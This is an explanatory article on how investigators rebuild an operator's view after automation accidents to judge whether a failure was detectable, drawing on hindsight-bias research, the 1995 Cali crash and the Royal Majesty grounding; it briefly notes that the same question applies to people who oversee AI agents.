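# Reconstructing what an operator could see, to test whether a failure was detectable

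## What does it mean to ask whether an operator could have detected a failure?

After an accident involving automation, investigators often have to decide whether the person in charge could have caught the problem in time. That person is the operator: a pilot, a ship's watch officer, a test driver in a self-driving car, anyone who runs or monitors an automated system. To answer, investigators rebuild the operator's situation moment by moment from display recordings, alarm logs, voice tapes and sometimes eye-tracking data. They then judge how likely a comparable person was to notice the trouble. Many of the ideas come from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and especially from work on aviation, medicine and nuclear power. The same question now arises about overseers, the people who supervise, approve or review what an AI agent does. (An AI agent is an AI system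 that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database.)

### Six questions about one valve

In this invented case, a cooling-water valve at a chemical plant sticks half shut at 02:14. On the third of the operator's four screens, a small indicator beside the valve's symbol turns from green to amber. After 20 seconds, the control software switches to a second sensor that still reads normal, and the indicator turns green again. The operator spends those 20 seconds on screen one, dealing with a high-level alarm from a storage tank. Forty minutes later, a reactor overheats. The investigators find the amber signal in the plant's data log and write that the failure "was displayed" and that the operator should have noticed it.

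The part about the display is true. But whether she could have detected the failure depends on six questions, and the investigators have answered two of them.

1. **Did any system record the failure?** Yes. The data log holds it.
2. **Did a display show it?** Yes, for 20 seconds, on screen three.
3. **Could a person with her tasks, goals and attention at that moment have noticed it?** The investigators do not say. They would have to consider the size of the indicator, where it sat, and what the tank alarm demanded of her.
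4. **Did she look at it?** Nobody knows. The log covers the valve and has nothing on her eyes.
5. **Did she understand it?** If valves in this plant turn amber whenever they move, thirty times a shift, she could have looked straight at the light and had no reason to think anything of it.
6. **Was there still time to act?** Perhaps forty minutes, perhaps much less, depending on when the reactor passed the point of rescue.

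An investigator can determine whether a signal was recorded and displayed from the log and the software specification. Neither answer depends on the operator, so showing that a signal was displayed does not establish that the operator could have detected the failure. Even an operator who sees the signal may misread it, or read it correctly ten seconds after the damage is done.

### Available, observable, detectable

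The amber light was *available*, meaning that it was physically present in the operator's surroundings, whether or not anyone would have noticed it. It was *observable* only if a person with the tasks, goals and attention of that moment could have noticed it. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) draws this distinction and credits it to *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994). *Behind Human Error* calls confusing the two the "equi-availability myth", the belief that if data are physically present, people should appreciate their significance in every context. Operators have to pick the few relevant readings out of a large field of changing ones, and this competes with their other work.

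Dekker's example is the airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after turning left, off its intended course. Boeing, which built the aircraft, later listed the indications that would have revealed the turn, including a curved path on the map display, a displaced course needle, about 16 degrees of bank on the attitude display, and moving heading indicators. Dekker objects that such a list does not explain why the crew missed the turn or read the indications differently at the time. The list also does not establish that every indication was available to the crew. Boeing qualified the map entry with "if selected" and wrote that the crew "may have" tuned the radio beacon that another entry depended on.

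The explosion aboard Apollo 13 is a harder case, because the controller responsible for the spacecraft's oxygen supply had the relevant data on his screen, and it would be odd to say that he was not monitoring. Woods and colleagues reconstruct his display as a page of digital values. Of the 54 that were changing, two changed abnormally when an oxygen tank exploded. He noticed afterwards that the tank had lost its pressure, among many other abnormal readings, but the team still needed 54 minutes to work out that an explosion in the oxygen system had caused the spreading faults.

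A failure is *detectable* when a comparable person is likely enough to notice and understand it early enough to act. "Likely enough" has no definite meaning until someone states a figure, and choosing and measuring that figure is a separate problem. Because the standard is a comparable person, one operator's inattention does not make a failure undetectable. If most drivers with the same task would have seen a pedestrian, the hazard was detectable, even though a driver absorbed in his phone could say, correctly in a narrow sense, that the pedestrian was not observable to him given where his attention was. Nor does a lucky catch make a failure detectable if nine colleagues in ten would have missed it.

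### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Investigators already know how things turned out when they ask these questions. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable or visible it was beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as an inability to recapture the feeling of uncertainty that came before the event.

The classic demonstration is an experiment that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.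 Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, with four different events, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, the subjects who had read that an outcome happened rated it more probable than those who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, the mean estimate for a British victory was 33.8% among subjects who read no ending and 57.2% among those who read that the British had won.

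Subjects also rated how much each detail in the passage mattered, on a seven-point scale. One detail was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one run it scored 5.78 among subjects who believed the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 among those given no ending. This result is probably the closest to the amber light, because readers gave a minor detail more weight once they knew what it led to.

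Two further experiments tested whether people can set aside their knowledge of the ending. Fischhoff gave new subjects an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it, but their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who had not known the ending, the shift was 8.7 points. An investigator judging an operator is in roughly the same position as this second group. Neither shift differed significantly from the original 10.8 points.

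The original vignettes seem less dependable than their fame suggests. The open-science group FORRT, on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three replications, one successful and two failed. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other failed replication, by Pinto (2024), added the same questions about depressive symptoms as Seda's and has a nearly identical summary of its result, so the two may not be independent. There is much more evidence for the bias itself than the vignettes. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports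 that researchers have found it in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. The article also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it.

Fischhoff's subjects estimated the odds of historical and clinical outcomes, and none of them judged whether someone in a control room would notice a light on a panel. Woods and colleagues nevertheless write that hindsight bias is "virtually always present" when someone claims that a thing should have been obvious. That seems too strong as a rule for deciding cases, because some things are obvious, such as a siren that sounds for ten minutes beside an idle operator. The bias is a reason to demand evidence for "she should have seen it", but it cannot show that the claim is false.

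Outcome bias is a separate error, though the two usually occur together. It means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. Woods and Cook describe the usual test in *Perspectives on Human Error*. Two groups of judges read the same facts about someone's performance, but one group is given a bad ending and the other a neutral one. The group given the bad ending rates the same actions more harshly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney found this among anaesthetists in 1991. Their judges consistently rated care as substandard when the case ended badly and rated identical care as up to standard when the ending was neutral.

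In the valve case, someone with hindsight bias would say "anyone would have seen the amber light". Someone with outcome bias would say "she was wrong to give the tank alarm her full attention", a criticism that few people would have made if the reactor had stayed cool. To guard against outcome bias, Woods and colleagues separate outcome failures, such as the overheated reactor, from process defects, either of which can occur without the other. A process defect is a departure from some standard for how people should handle such problems.

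### "The operator failed to monitor"

An operator who missed data that were available to her may not have been paying attention. This is usually called complacency, which means monitoring automation less than the situation warrants. Whether complacency explains missed failures is disputed.

Woods and Cook describe reviewers who cannot understand how anyone missed what now looks plain, and who conclude that the people involved "didn't try hard enough". Their remedy is to urge people to try harder and to punish those who fail again. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, a handbook for investigators, argues that large psychological labels "hide more than they explain". This criticism applies to complacency whenever the only evidence for it is the missed signal. Investigators are then reasoning in a circle, because they infer that the operator was complacent from the fact that she missed a light,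 and then use her complacency to explain why she missed it.

The charge can have real content, but it needs a standard for how often a conscientious operator would have checked, a record of how often this one did, and evidence of what the checks would have revealed. Investigators can easily forget the last of these. Suppose the plant's procedures call for a look at screen three every two minutes, and the amber light is too small to attract attention by itself. A 20-second signal that begins at a random moment will overlap with one of those looks one time in six (20 seconds out of 120), so an operator who followed the procedure perfectly would miss the valve five times in six. Even if investigators proved that the real operator had ignored screen three all night, her neglect would explain rather little, because she would probably have missed the signal anyway.

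The verdict would be different if the light had stayed amber until the reactor overheated. About twenty scheduled checks would have fallen within those forty minutes, so "she failed to monitor" would be a serious explanation, provided that amber had a definite meaning in that plant.

### What people use the answer for

Investigators ask whether an operator could have detected a failure partly to explain why she acted as she did. They usually start from the local rationality principle, which holds that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and attention at the time. If someone handling a tank alarm could not have observed the light, investigators have no lapse of attention to explain, and they turn to the alarm and the layout of the screens.

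The question also matters for redesign. Woods and Cook recount how investigators of American military aircraft accidents in the 1940s blamed the pilots, because the aircraft could fly and the instruments had shown the necessary data. In 1947 the psychologists Fitts and Jones studied how pilots used those cockpits. They found that pilots misread certain instruments and operated the wrong controls relatively often, especially when the workload was high, and they could trace these errors to the design. Other pilots had flown the same aircraft without crashing, partly because they often caught such slips before they caused harm. The useful response was to change the displays and the control layout, which a verdict of pilot error would not have prompted.

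The answer also affects who is held responsible, which is where a mistake does the most harm to a particular person. Dekker cites the 1994 crash of a military helicopter on a Scottish hillside, which killed all 29 people on board. The official inquiry found the two dead pilots guilty of gross negligence, but according to a newspaper account he quotes, nobody seriously investigated 160 reports of uncommanded control movements in computerised helicopters. (The British government set aside the negligence finding in 2011.) Fischhoff thought that castigating people who err in fallible systems, without admitting the fallibility and trying to improve the system, is "both unfair and self-defeating".

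These uses do not all need the same evidence. The 20 seconds alone would justify the manager of the invented plant in making the amber light stay on until someone acknowledges it, regardless of where the operator was looking. To justify disciplining her, he would need to know where she was looking and how many of her colleagues would have noticed the light with the same tank alarm in front of them.

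## What is the local rationality principle, and what does it ask of investigators?

The local rationality principle holds that people do what makes sense to them at the time. It grew out of a dispute about rational choice. Economists in the 1950s commonly modelled a decision-maker as someone who compares every option and picks the best. The American social scientist Herbert Simon objected in 1957 that the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is very small compared with the size of the problems. Under his principle of bounded rationality, people settle for an option that is good enough. He called this satisficing.

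Error researchers had their own reasons to want such an idea. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, reports that the people who made errors in the early studies were often as perplexed by them as the psychologists were. Woods and colleagues combined Simon's limits with the computer scientist Allen Newell's principle that people use what they know to pursue their goals. They concluded that behaviour is "rational, though possibly erroneous" from the person's own position, and called this local rationality. Dekker then turned it into a question to guide investigations: why did this assessment or action make sense to the person at the time?

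### What the principle claims

In this principle, knowledge means what came to mind, which is often less than what the person had learned. Woods and Cook use "inert knowledge" for what people know but fail to recall when they need it. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian investigation of the 1995 crash, describes a likely example. American Airlines had trained both pilots in the hazards of flying in South America, but the investigators suggest that the training had too little impact for the pilots to recall it under stress.

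Attention determines which of the available data people take in, and what they attend to depends partly on what they already believe is happening. Their goals also often conflict. For example, an anaesthetist wants a patient's blood pressure high enough to supply the heart muscle with oxygen but low enough to reduce the heart's workload, while the surgeon may want it low to limit bleeding.

A locally rational action can still be incorrect, careless or blameworthy. Woods and Cook state that "rational" here does not mean consistent with outside standards such as policies or procedures. Woods and colleagues accept that some assessments and actions are "clearly erroneous". A pilot can have an understandable reason for typing something that he should have checked, as seems to have happened near Cali.

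### One letter in the flight computer

American Airlines Flight 965 was descending towards Cali from the north, at night, with 163 people aboard. The controller offered a straight-in landing on runway 19 instead of the planned approach to runway 01, and the crew accepted. The captain then got permission to fly direct to Rozo, a radio beacon near the runway. One of the pilots entered the letter R, which identified Rozo on the approach chart, but in the flight computer R meant Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá about 130 miles away. The aircraft turned left towards Bogotá. The crew later turned back to the right, still descending, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing everyone except four passengers.

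The company that supplied the navigation data told Aeronautica Civil that the Colombian government had assigned the letter R to both the Romeo and Rozo beacons, but the database could not hold duplicates. The company gave R to Romeo because it was in Bogotá, the larger city, so pilots who wanted Rozo had to type its full name. In simulator tests, entering R produced a list of beacons ordered by distance from the aircraft, with Romeo at the top and Rozo missing.

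According to the official findings, as published by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, nobody had told the crew about this mismatch and they did not know of it. A pilot who read R on the chart, typed R and accepted the nearest beacon therefore had good reason to think he had selected Rozo. Under the local rationality principle, investigators look for this kind of explanation. It also suggests what to fix, because any crew with the same chart and computer could make the same entry.

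The entry was still careless by the airline's own rules. According to the findings, the pilot executed it without verifying it or getting the other pilot's approval. A check might well have caught the error. In the simulator, a dashed white line pointed off the map towards the east-northeast as soon as the pilot entered R, and the aircraft did not turn until he confirmed the entry.

### How hindsight gets into a report

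Dekker describes three ways in which knowing the outcome distorts an investigator's account. One is grouping scattered remarks under a single theme, which he argues the Cali report does with hurry. The flight had left Miami almost two hours late. At 21:26:01, the captain asked the first officer to "keep the speed up in the descent", apparently to protect the flight attendants' rest time. At 21:36:38, he proposed the straight-in landing, and the first officer replied, "Yeah, we'll have to scramble to get down. We can do it." These remarks were ten and a half minutes apart, and each had its own context. Dekker concludes that the investigator created the theme of hurry, and that the resulting story consists of tautologies.

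This goes too far, partly because Dekker himself regroups the evidence when he quotes the report. He shortens it so that the captain's request for speed appears to be the "evidence of the hurried nature of the tasks performed". In the original, the two passages are separated by a list of eight tasks, including finding the new chart, entering the new approach and recalculating speeds. The phrase refers to the interval of well under two minutes between accepting the runway and passing the Tulua beacon, where the approach began. The first officer's "scramble" is also direct evidence of time pressure, since he was under it himself. The record gives weaker support to the longer story, in which the late departure and the flight attendants' rest led the crew to accept the runway.

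Another distortion is to treat what people could have done as an explanation of what they did. The Cali crew could have refused runway 19, or abandoned the approach later. Aeronautica Civil lists four signs that should have made them abandon it, including their trouble locating the two beacons and more than a minute of flight at roughly a right angle to the published course. Dekker grants that such alternatives may help in devising countermeasures. But they do not explain why the pilots continued, and they make a flight look like a series of decisions that the crew kept getting wrong. He argues that the people involved probably saw no compelling reason to reassess.

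That fits the acceptance of the runway, which Aeronautica Civil explains similarly, saying that both pilots had probably taken such offers before and landed without incident. It fits the last minutes less well. About two minutes before impact, the pilots were debating which way to turn, and the captain said, with an expletive, that they had got themselves into a mess. They were clearly reassessing their route, yet they did not stop the descent. An explanation of the crash has to account for both the reassessment and the continued descent.

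Investigators may also judge people against rules or data they pick out afterwards. The rule about verifying computer entries existed before the crash, but it stands out now because investigators know which entry was wrong. Dekker argues that actual behaviour almost always departs somewhat from written guidance, on uneventful flights as well as fatal ones. To explain the crash by the skipped check, an investigator would need to know how often other crews skipped it, and why.

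Boeing's list of indications that the aircraft was turning does the same with data. It leaves out what else the pilots were doing and where they were looking, so it can show at most that the indications were available.

The crew did notice the turn, though late. SKYbrary's *B752, vicinity Cali Colombia, 1995*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, reports that they realised it was taking them off their desired track. At 21:38:49, less than two minutes after the turn began, the first officer asked, "where are we". The Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, reports that the crew selected a new heading 87 seconds into the turn. They seem to have missed where the turn had put them in relation to the mountains, and nothing on Boeing's list would have shown them that. Aeronautica Civil found no evidence that either pilot recognised the terrain before the ground-proximity warning at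 21:41:15. The map display did not show terrain, and the approach chart marked high ground only with dots and elevations. Even if Boeing's list proved that the turn was obvious, it would not explain why the crew did not recognise the terrain, which was the fatal part of the failure.

### Objections to the principle

An obvious objection is that local rationality can make any act look reasonable. Suppose a driver watches a film on his phone while his car steers itself. His behaviour makes sense if he wants to pass the time, believes the car will brake for obstacles, and has his attention on the film. An investigator who is free to choose a person's goals and beliefs can make almost anyone's behaviour look reasonable.

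The reply is that "made sense to him" is a description, and approval needs a separate argument. Woods and colleagues suggest comparing the person with neutral observers, their term for similar practitioners in the same situation who don't know the outcome. If most pilots would also have entered R, the entry was ordinary, but skipping the map check before confirming it was unusual if nearly all of them would have checked. This answers the complaint in principle, but only for investigators who make the comparison. Dekker's wording invites confusion between description and approval, because he says people do things that are "reasonable, or rational", and most readers will take "reasonable" as praise.

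The principle is hard to falsify. Dekker writes that what people do has to make sense to them, "otherwise they would not do it". He calls this an empirical regularity, but no observation of a deliberate act could contradict it. Taken literally, the sentence is also false of slips. The wartime pilots who reached for one control and moved another did not mean to. Woods and Cook use the principle to explain how people form intentions, which excludes slips. Woods and colleagues call it an assumption, which seems more accurate. Investigators can use the assumption to decide what to look for, but finding it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

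A reconstruction of a particular accident, by contrast, can be wrong. Dekker requires investigators to leave a trace that others can follow from the record to the conclusion. He objects to jumping from a single misjudgment to "loss of situation awareness" (a failure to grasp what is happening and what will happen next), because nobody else can verify the step. For example, the claim that the Cali crew believed they were flying to Rozo rests on the captain's radio request to go there, the entry for R that investigators recovered from the flight computer's memory, and the confusion that followed the turn. A remark about Romeo or Bogotá on the voice recording just before the turn would have counted heavily against the claim.

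Dekker also quotes Woods, who demands that investigators identify and resolve all anomalies in their interpretation. At 21:40:01, the captain asked whether the controller wanted them to go to Tulua, although the aircraft had already passed it. Confusion between Rozo and Romeo does not explain this question, but an earlier computer entry helps explain it. When the captain selected a direct course to Cali, the computer removed every point in between from the display, including Tulua, and the crew passed that beacon without realising it. Investigators who considered only the confusion over the letter R would have missed this second design problem.

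Even so, more than one account can fit everything known. Aeronautica Civil offers six possible reasons why the crew did not recognise the terrain, including the darkness, the first officer's reliance on the captain and the pilots' familiarity with mountain flying. Resolving anomalies can rule out a bad account but may not decide between these six. Dekker concedes that any such explanation remains "a fictional story, an approximation", open to revision.

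Researchers can test the approach more severely by predicting which situations will cause trouble. Woods and colleagues describe a nuclear plant fault in which a tube breaks and water leaks from the reactor's primary cooling system into the secondary one. Radiation on the secondary side normally reveals the fault. If the radiation monitors have failed, the main remaining clue is an unusually high water level in one steam generator, which takes time to appear. A computer model of a problem-solver with limited knowledge and attention was slower to diagnose the fault in this case, as were experienced crews. A different result would have counted against the model. But the cited crew study dates from 1982 and the modelling from 1990, so the model matched results that were already known, which is weaker support than a successful forecast.

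The principle is compatible with a finding of negligence, although it cannot establish one. Negligence usually means falling below a standard of care, and people can do that for reasons that seem good to them at the time. This answers the most serious objection in practice, that nothing is left to blame if every act made sense to the person who did it.

The standard has to come from elsewhere, and a rulebook alone is a poor source. Woods and colleagues describe a flight simulator study in which a flight engineer learned that one fuel gauge was out of order and departed from the standard fuel procedure as a precaution. This was an error under the procedure, but it prevented all the later failures that the experimenters had planned. Woods and colleagues therefore ask anyone who calls a process faulty to state the standard they are using.

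Investigators also have to apply the principle to everyone. The people who gave the letter R to Bogotá had a sensible reason: they wanted to serve the largest number of users. If a sensible reason were a defence, it would clear them and the airline's managers as well as the pilots. Woods and colleagues seem aware of this difficulty. Their book opens with a parable in which reformers shift the blame for an accident from an operator to the designers and managers, who protest that they could not have known the consequences. Someone in the crowd reminds the reformers that they have the benefit of hindsight, and the reformers do not know what to say.

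## How is a timeline of the operator's situation built?

Investigators build a timeline to learn what the operator faced at the moment of an action and why the action made sense. They use a technique called process tracing, which David Woods describes in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993). They work out how the incident unfolded, which cues were available, which ones people noticed, and how they interpreted them. In cockpits and control rooms, investigators set a record of what people did beside a record of what the machinery was doing.

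Dekker gives accident investigators five steps that follow the same plan. One of his examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran onto a shoal ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt. The official American investigation, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), found that the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The cable to the GPS antenna had come loose about an hour after departure on 9 June. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. The estimates did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The autopilot did not detect the switch and steered by the estimates for the next 33 hours.

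### From log entries to psychology

Dekker's first step is to list events in the language of the work. An entry might be "the second officer switched from autopilot to manual steering" rather than "the second officer lost situation awareness". Even "decision making" and "diagnosis" are too broad at this stage, because each covers a lot of behaviour. Investigators look for changes in the machinery, actions people took to influence it, and shifts in behaviour that suggest someone had realised something. On the Royal Majesty, the first clear shift came at about 22:20, five minutes before the ship grounded, when it veered unexpectedly and the second officer took over the steering. Nothing the officers are known to have done earlier suggests that they doubted their position.

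Investigators then have to divide a long sequence into episodes, preferably where the task or the situation changed. For the Royal Majesty, the episodes would be leaving harbour, the ocean passage, the approach to the Boston traffic lanes, and the last watch. These divide the voyage better than its nine four-hour watches do. Investigators also have to choose where the timeline starts, and Dekker asks them to explain their choice. The loss of the satellite signal is a sensible starting point here, although relevant events came before it. The cruise line had moved the antenna four months earlier, and people had since walked past the exposed cable and, at some point, painted over it.

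In the third step, investigators reconstruct how the world looked during each episode by matching instrument readings to what people were doing. This step establishes only what information was available, and working out exactly how a given display looked is a large, separate job.

The fourth step covers people's goals, attention and knowledge. Investigators ask what was normal at that stage of the work, what people were doing with the equipment, and how they had divided the tasks. An officer on the ocean passage had to keep the ship on its track and plot its position every hour. All the deck officers also knew one kind of GPS trouble, which they called "chopping". The radar map jumped about and an alarm usually sounded, so in their experience a failing GPS was hard to miss.

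Psychological concepts come last, and investigators have to link each one to evidence in the timeline. The NTSB uses the term primary/backup inversion for cases in which people come to depend on a backup warning and stop checking the primary indication. The primary indication here was a pair of abbreviations on the GPS receiver, SOL and DR, which meant that it had no valid satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The backup was the alarm that went off during chopping. The officers' testimony about chopping and their failure to notice the abbreviations when no alarm sounded both support this explanation. Dekker also values concepts because they allow comparisons between accidents. The NTSB saw the same inversion in the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines flight at Detroit, where the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the wing flaps.

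### Clocks, uncertainty and gaps

The clocks on different recorders rarely match. To align two recordings, investigators find an event that both captured. If an alarm appears at 14:02:10 in a data log and 14:03:25 on a voice tape, the tape's clock is 75 seconds ahead of the log's. Investigators then use a second shared event, some hours later, to check whether the gap is growing. If it has reached 81 seconds after six hours, the tape's clock is gaining one second an hour on the log's, and they can correct the entries in between.

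The Royal Majesty's bell log automatically recorded engine settings, course and speed in Greenwich time. The NTSB converted its entries to local time. The officers recorded departure at 12:03 in their handwritten log, and the bell log's course readings, which fluctuated at the pier, settled close to due east by 12:06. The two clocks therefore seem to agree within a few minutes.

A wrong time zone can cause a larger error. The NTSB states that its times are eastern standard time, but Boston is on daylight time in June, which is one hour ahead. The chief officer testified that glare from the setting sun hid a buoy at about 19:20. The sun set in that area at about 20:10 daylight time, or 19:10 standard time. The sun had to be above the horizon to cause the glare, so the NTSB's times are probably daylight time. The discrepancy doesn't change the order of events on board, but it would matter when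 adding tides or darkness to the timeline.

Each entry also needs a margin of error. The closest entries in the bell log are about 16 seconds apart, so investigators can probably use it to time the loss of signal to within about 16 seconds. A lookout's "about 20:30" could easily be wrong by ten minutes. When sources conflict, investigators should keep both versions until they can choose between them. For example, the NTSB report gives the ship's departure from Bermuda as 12:03 in one passage and 14:00 in another. The bell log supports the earlier time.

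A timeline should show its gaps. The NTSB's analysis mentions a flashing red light on the port bow, but its narrative of the last watch does not include the sighting, so it cannot be given a time. There is also almost no record of what the officers did between the afternoon of 9 June and noon on 10 June, apart from their statement that the trip was uneventful. A timeline that moved straight from one well-documented event to the next would hide this second gap, which covers more than half the voyage.

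### What witnesses can and cannot supply

Woods's chapter distinguishes what people say as part of a task from what they say about their own thinking. The Coast Guard's recording of radio traffic near Nantucket is an example of the first, and the officers' testimony at the hearing a few days later is mostly the second. Woods warns against asking people to analyse their own mental processes. Investigators will usually learn more by asking what someone was trying to do, what he expected next, and what a signal normally meant to him.

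Operators can recall goals, habits and local vocabulary, which instruments do not record. Investigators learned from the crew about chopping and how the officers dealt with it. The officers switched the autopilot to another mode before acknowledging the alarm, because otherwise the autopilot accepted the bad position data.

Memory is much less reliable on exact times and on whether a routine check was done on a particular day. The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land, at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June. He recalled that Loran-C showed the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. By then the ship was probably 14 or 15 miles west-southwest of the GPS position, and the NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C had malfunctioned. He may have misread the receiver or given a false account. He may also have remembered his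 usual check instead of that day's, since a difference of about a mile was normal on parts of this route.

One technique in Woods's chapter is to record people at work and have them comment later while watching the recording. The recording shows them the order of events, so they don't have to remember it. It can also show them things they didn't notice at the time, which they may then sincerely report having seen. Interviewers can reduce this risk by taking an account before playing the recording and keeping the two sets of answers separate. The NTSB cites no voice or video recording from the Royal Majesty's bridge that would have allowed this.

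Investigators may also need to question a witness again as they fill in the timeline. After a Coast Guard hearing on the grounding of a cruise ship, the NTSB learned that two fishing boats had seen the ship in the wrong place and tried to call it on channel 16, the distress and calling frequency. Nobody had asked the second officer whether he was listening to that channel, and by then the cruise line had dismissed him and he had left the country. The grounding had happened in international waters, so the NTSB had no power to question witnesses itself and depended on the hearing.

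### The voyage as a timeline

In the table, R marks information from a recorder, a log or the radio recording, T marks testimony, and E marks an estimate or inference. Nobody recorded the ship's actual rate of drift, so the early position errors are based on an assumed steady rate of about half a mile an hour (17 miles in 33 hours).

One check on the estimate uses a buoy that the chief officer probably misidentified. He expected to see the BA buoy, which marked the entrance to the traffic lanes. The NTSB thinks he probably saw the AR buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles from BA. The radar target appeared where the map placed BA, so the map must have been wrong by roughly the distance between the two buoys. Assuming steady drift gives almost the same error for that time.

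| Time | True state | What the bridge displayed | What the officers were doing | What an independent source would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:30 | GPS working (R) | Correct position (E) | Navigator compares GPS with Loran-C as the harbour pilot leaves (T) | Loran-C within about a mile of GPS (T) |
| 12:52 to 13:12 | Satellite signal fails, returns at 13:09, fails for good at 13:11:46 (R) | GPS receiver: a one-second chirp at each failure, with SOL and DR in small letters. Main console: no change (E) | Turning onto the course for Boston shortly before 13:00 (R). Nobody knows who was near the receiver | No position error to find yet (E) |
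| 20:00 | About 3 miles off track (E) | Receiver: SOL and DR. Console: on track (E) | Change of watch; no detailed account | Loran-C about 3 miles from GPS (E) |
| 10 June, 12:00 to 16:00 | 12 to 14 miles off (E) | As above (E) | Navigator plots hourly GPS positions and, he says, often looks at Loran-C (T) | Loran-C 12 to 14 miles from GPS (E) |
| 17:00 and 18:00 | 14 to 15 miles off (E) | As above (E) | Chief officer plots GPS positions and recalls Loran-C a mile to the southeast (T) | Loran-C 14 to 15 miles to the west-southwest (E) |
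| 18:45 to 19:20 | About 15 miles off, passing the AR buoy (E) | Radar target where the map places the BA buoy (T) | Chief officer takes it for BA without seeing it, and later tells the master that BA has passed (T) | A clear view of the buoy, or Loran-C (E) |
| 20:30 to 20:46 | About 16 miles west of the lanes (R) | Ship halfway between the BA and BB buoys (E) | Second officer acknowledges lookouts' reports of a yellow light and high red lights. Master visits and checks the chart and map (T) | Red lights on Nantucket's radio towers (E). A fishing boat calls "the cruise boat" and gives its position (R) |
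| 21:45 to 22:10 | Among the shoals (E) | Map: on track. Radar: no BB buoy (T) | Second officer tells the master he has seen BB. Master visits again (T) | Less than 3 metres of water under the keel in places (E) |
| 22:10 to 22:25 | Approaching the shoal, then aground | Map: on track (E) | Second officer acknowledges a report of blue and white water ahead. He takes manual control at about 22:20 (T) | Nantucket less than 10 miles away on a longer radar range. Loran-C gives the true position (T) |

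The NTSB writes that the crew failed to detect the faulty navigation "for more than 34 hours". It counts from departure, so the figure includes nearly an hour when nothing was wrong. The navigator's comparison at 12:30, which the NTSB might otherwise count as a failed check, took place 22 minutes before the first loss of signal.

### When the error was there to be seen

The receiver displayed the loss of signal from 12:52 on 9 June, with a short break, until after the grounding. Neither it nor any other display on the bridge showed the resulting position error, because the main console showed the ship on its track throughout. An operator could detect the error only by comparing the GPS position with Loran-C or with the world outside. Two hours after the signal failed for good, the two receivers would have differed by about a mile, which was still normal near Bermuda. By 20:00 the difference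 was probably about three miles, so anyone making the comparison that evening could have detected the error, which kept growing.

Whether the warning was observable depends on the officers' routine. Both receivers were in the chart room, behind the main console, where an officer at the console was unlikely to hear the chirp or read the small letters. But the master required an hourly plot, and officers took the coordinates from the same small GPS screen that displayed SOL and DR. If they kept to the schedule, they read that screen 33 times between 14:00 on 9 June and 22:00 the next day. The letters were therefore observable, at least in the sense that an officer could have noticed them without leaving his task. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant, but testified that they had not seen them.

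The crew did notice the letters immediately after the grounding. The display was the same, but they were now looking for something wrong with the GPS. This shows that the letters were legible, but it is weak evidence of how likely an officer copying down coordinates was to notice them, especially as he had often seen the same letters during harmless episodes of chopping.

The hourly plots were also the best chances to cross-check, since the Loran-C was close by. The second officer testified that he did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer had another chance with the supposed BA buoy, but this chance was harder to recognise because of the glare and because the buoy appeared when expected.

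The second officer had several more chances to detect the failure during the last watch. He could have looked for the source of the red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see because the lights are about 30 miles away. He could have pressed a button to display the water depth on the console. He had also shortened the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, and the NTSB concluded that the longer range would have revealed Nantucket. An automatic depth warning should also have alerted him, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero instead of the usual 3 metres. No officer noticed this during the voyage.

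### Two accounts of the officers

The NTSB concluded that the officers' monitoring of the GPS was deficient throughout the voyage, that they should have compared it with Loran-C, and that relying solely on the alarm was inappropriate. It also found that the chief officer and the second officer had not followed good watchkeeping practice. Its statement of probable cause lists the officers' "overreliance" on automation, the second officer's failure to act on several cues, inadequate training by the cruise line, and deficiencies in the equipment and procedures.

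*On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs the grounding from the crew's perspective and describes how automation creates new ways for errors to arise and delays the opportunities to detect them. The timeline shows such a delay, as the GPS signal failed during the navigator's watch and the ship grounded during the second officer's, more than a day later. In between, the evidence in front of each officer was consistent. The GPS had been reliable for over three years. The hourly plots agreed with the map, but only because both used the same GPS data. The alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, so it stayed silent once the GPS had switched modes and both were calculated from the same compass and speed readings. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know about this limitation.

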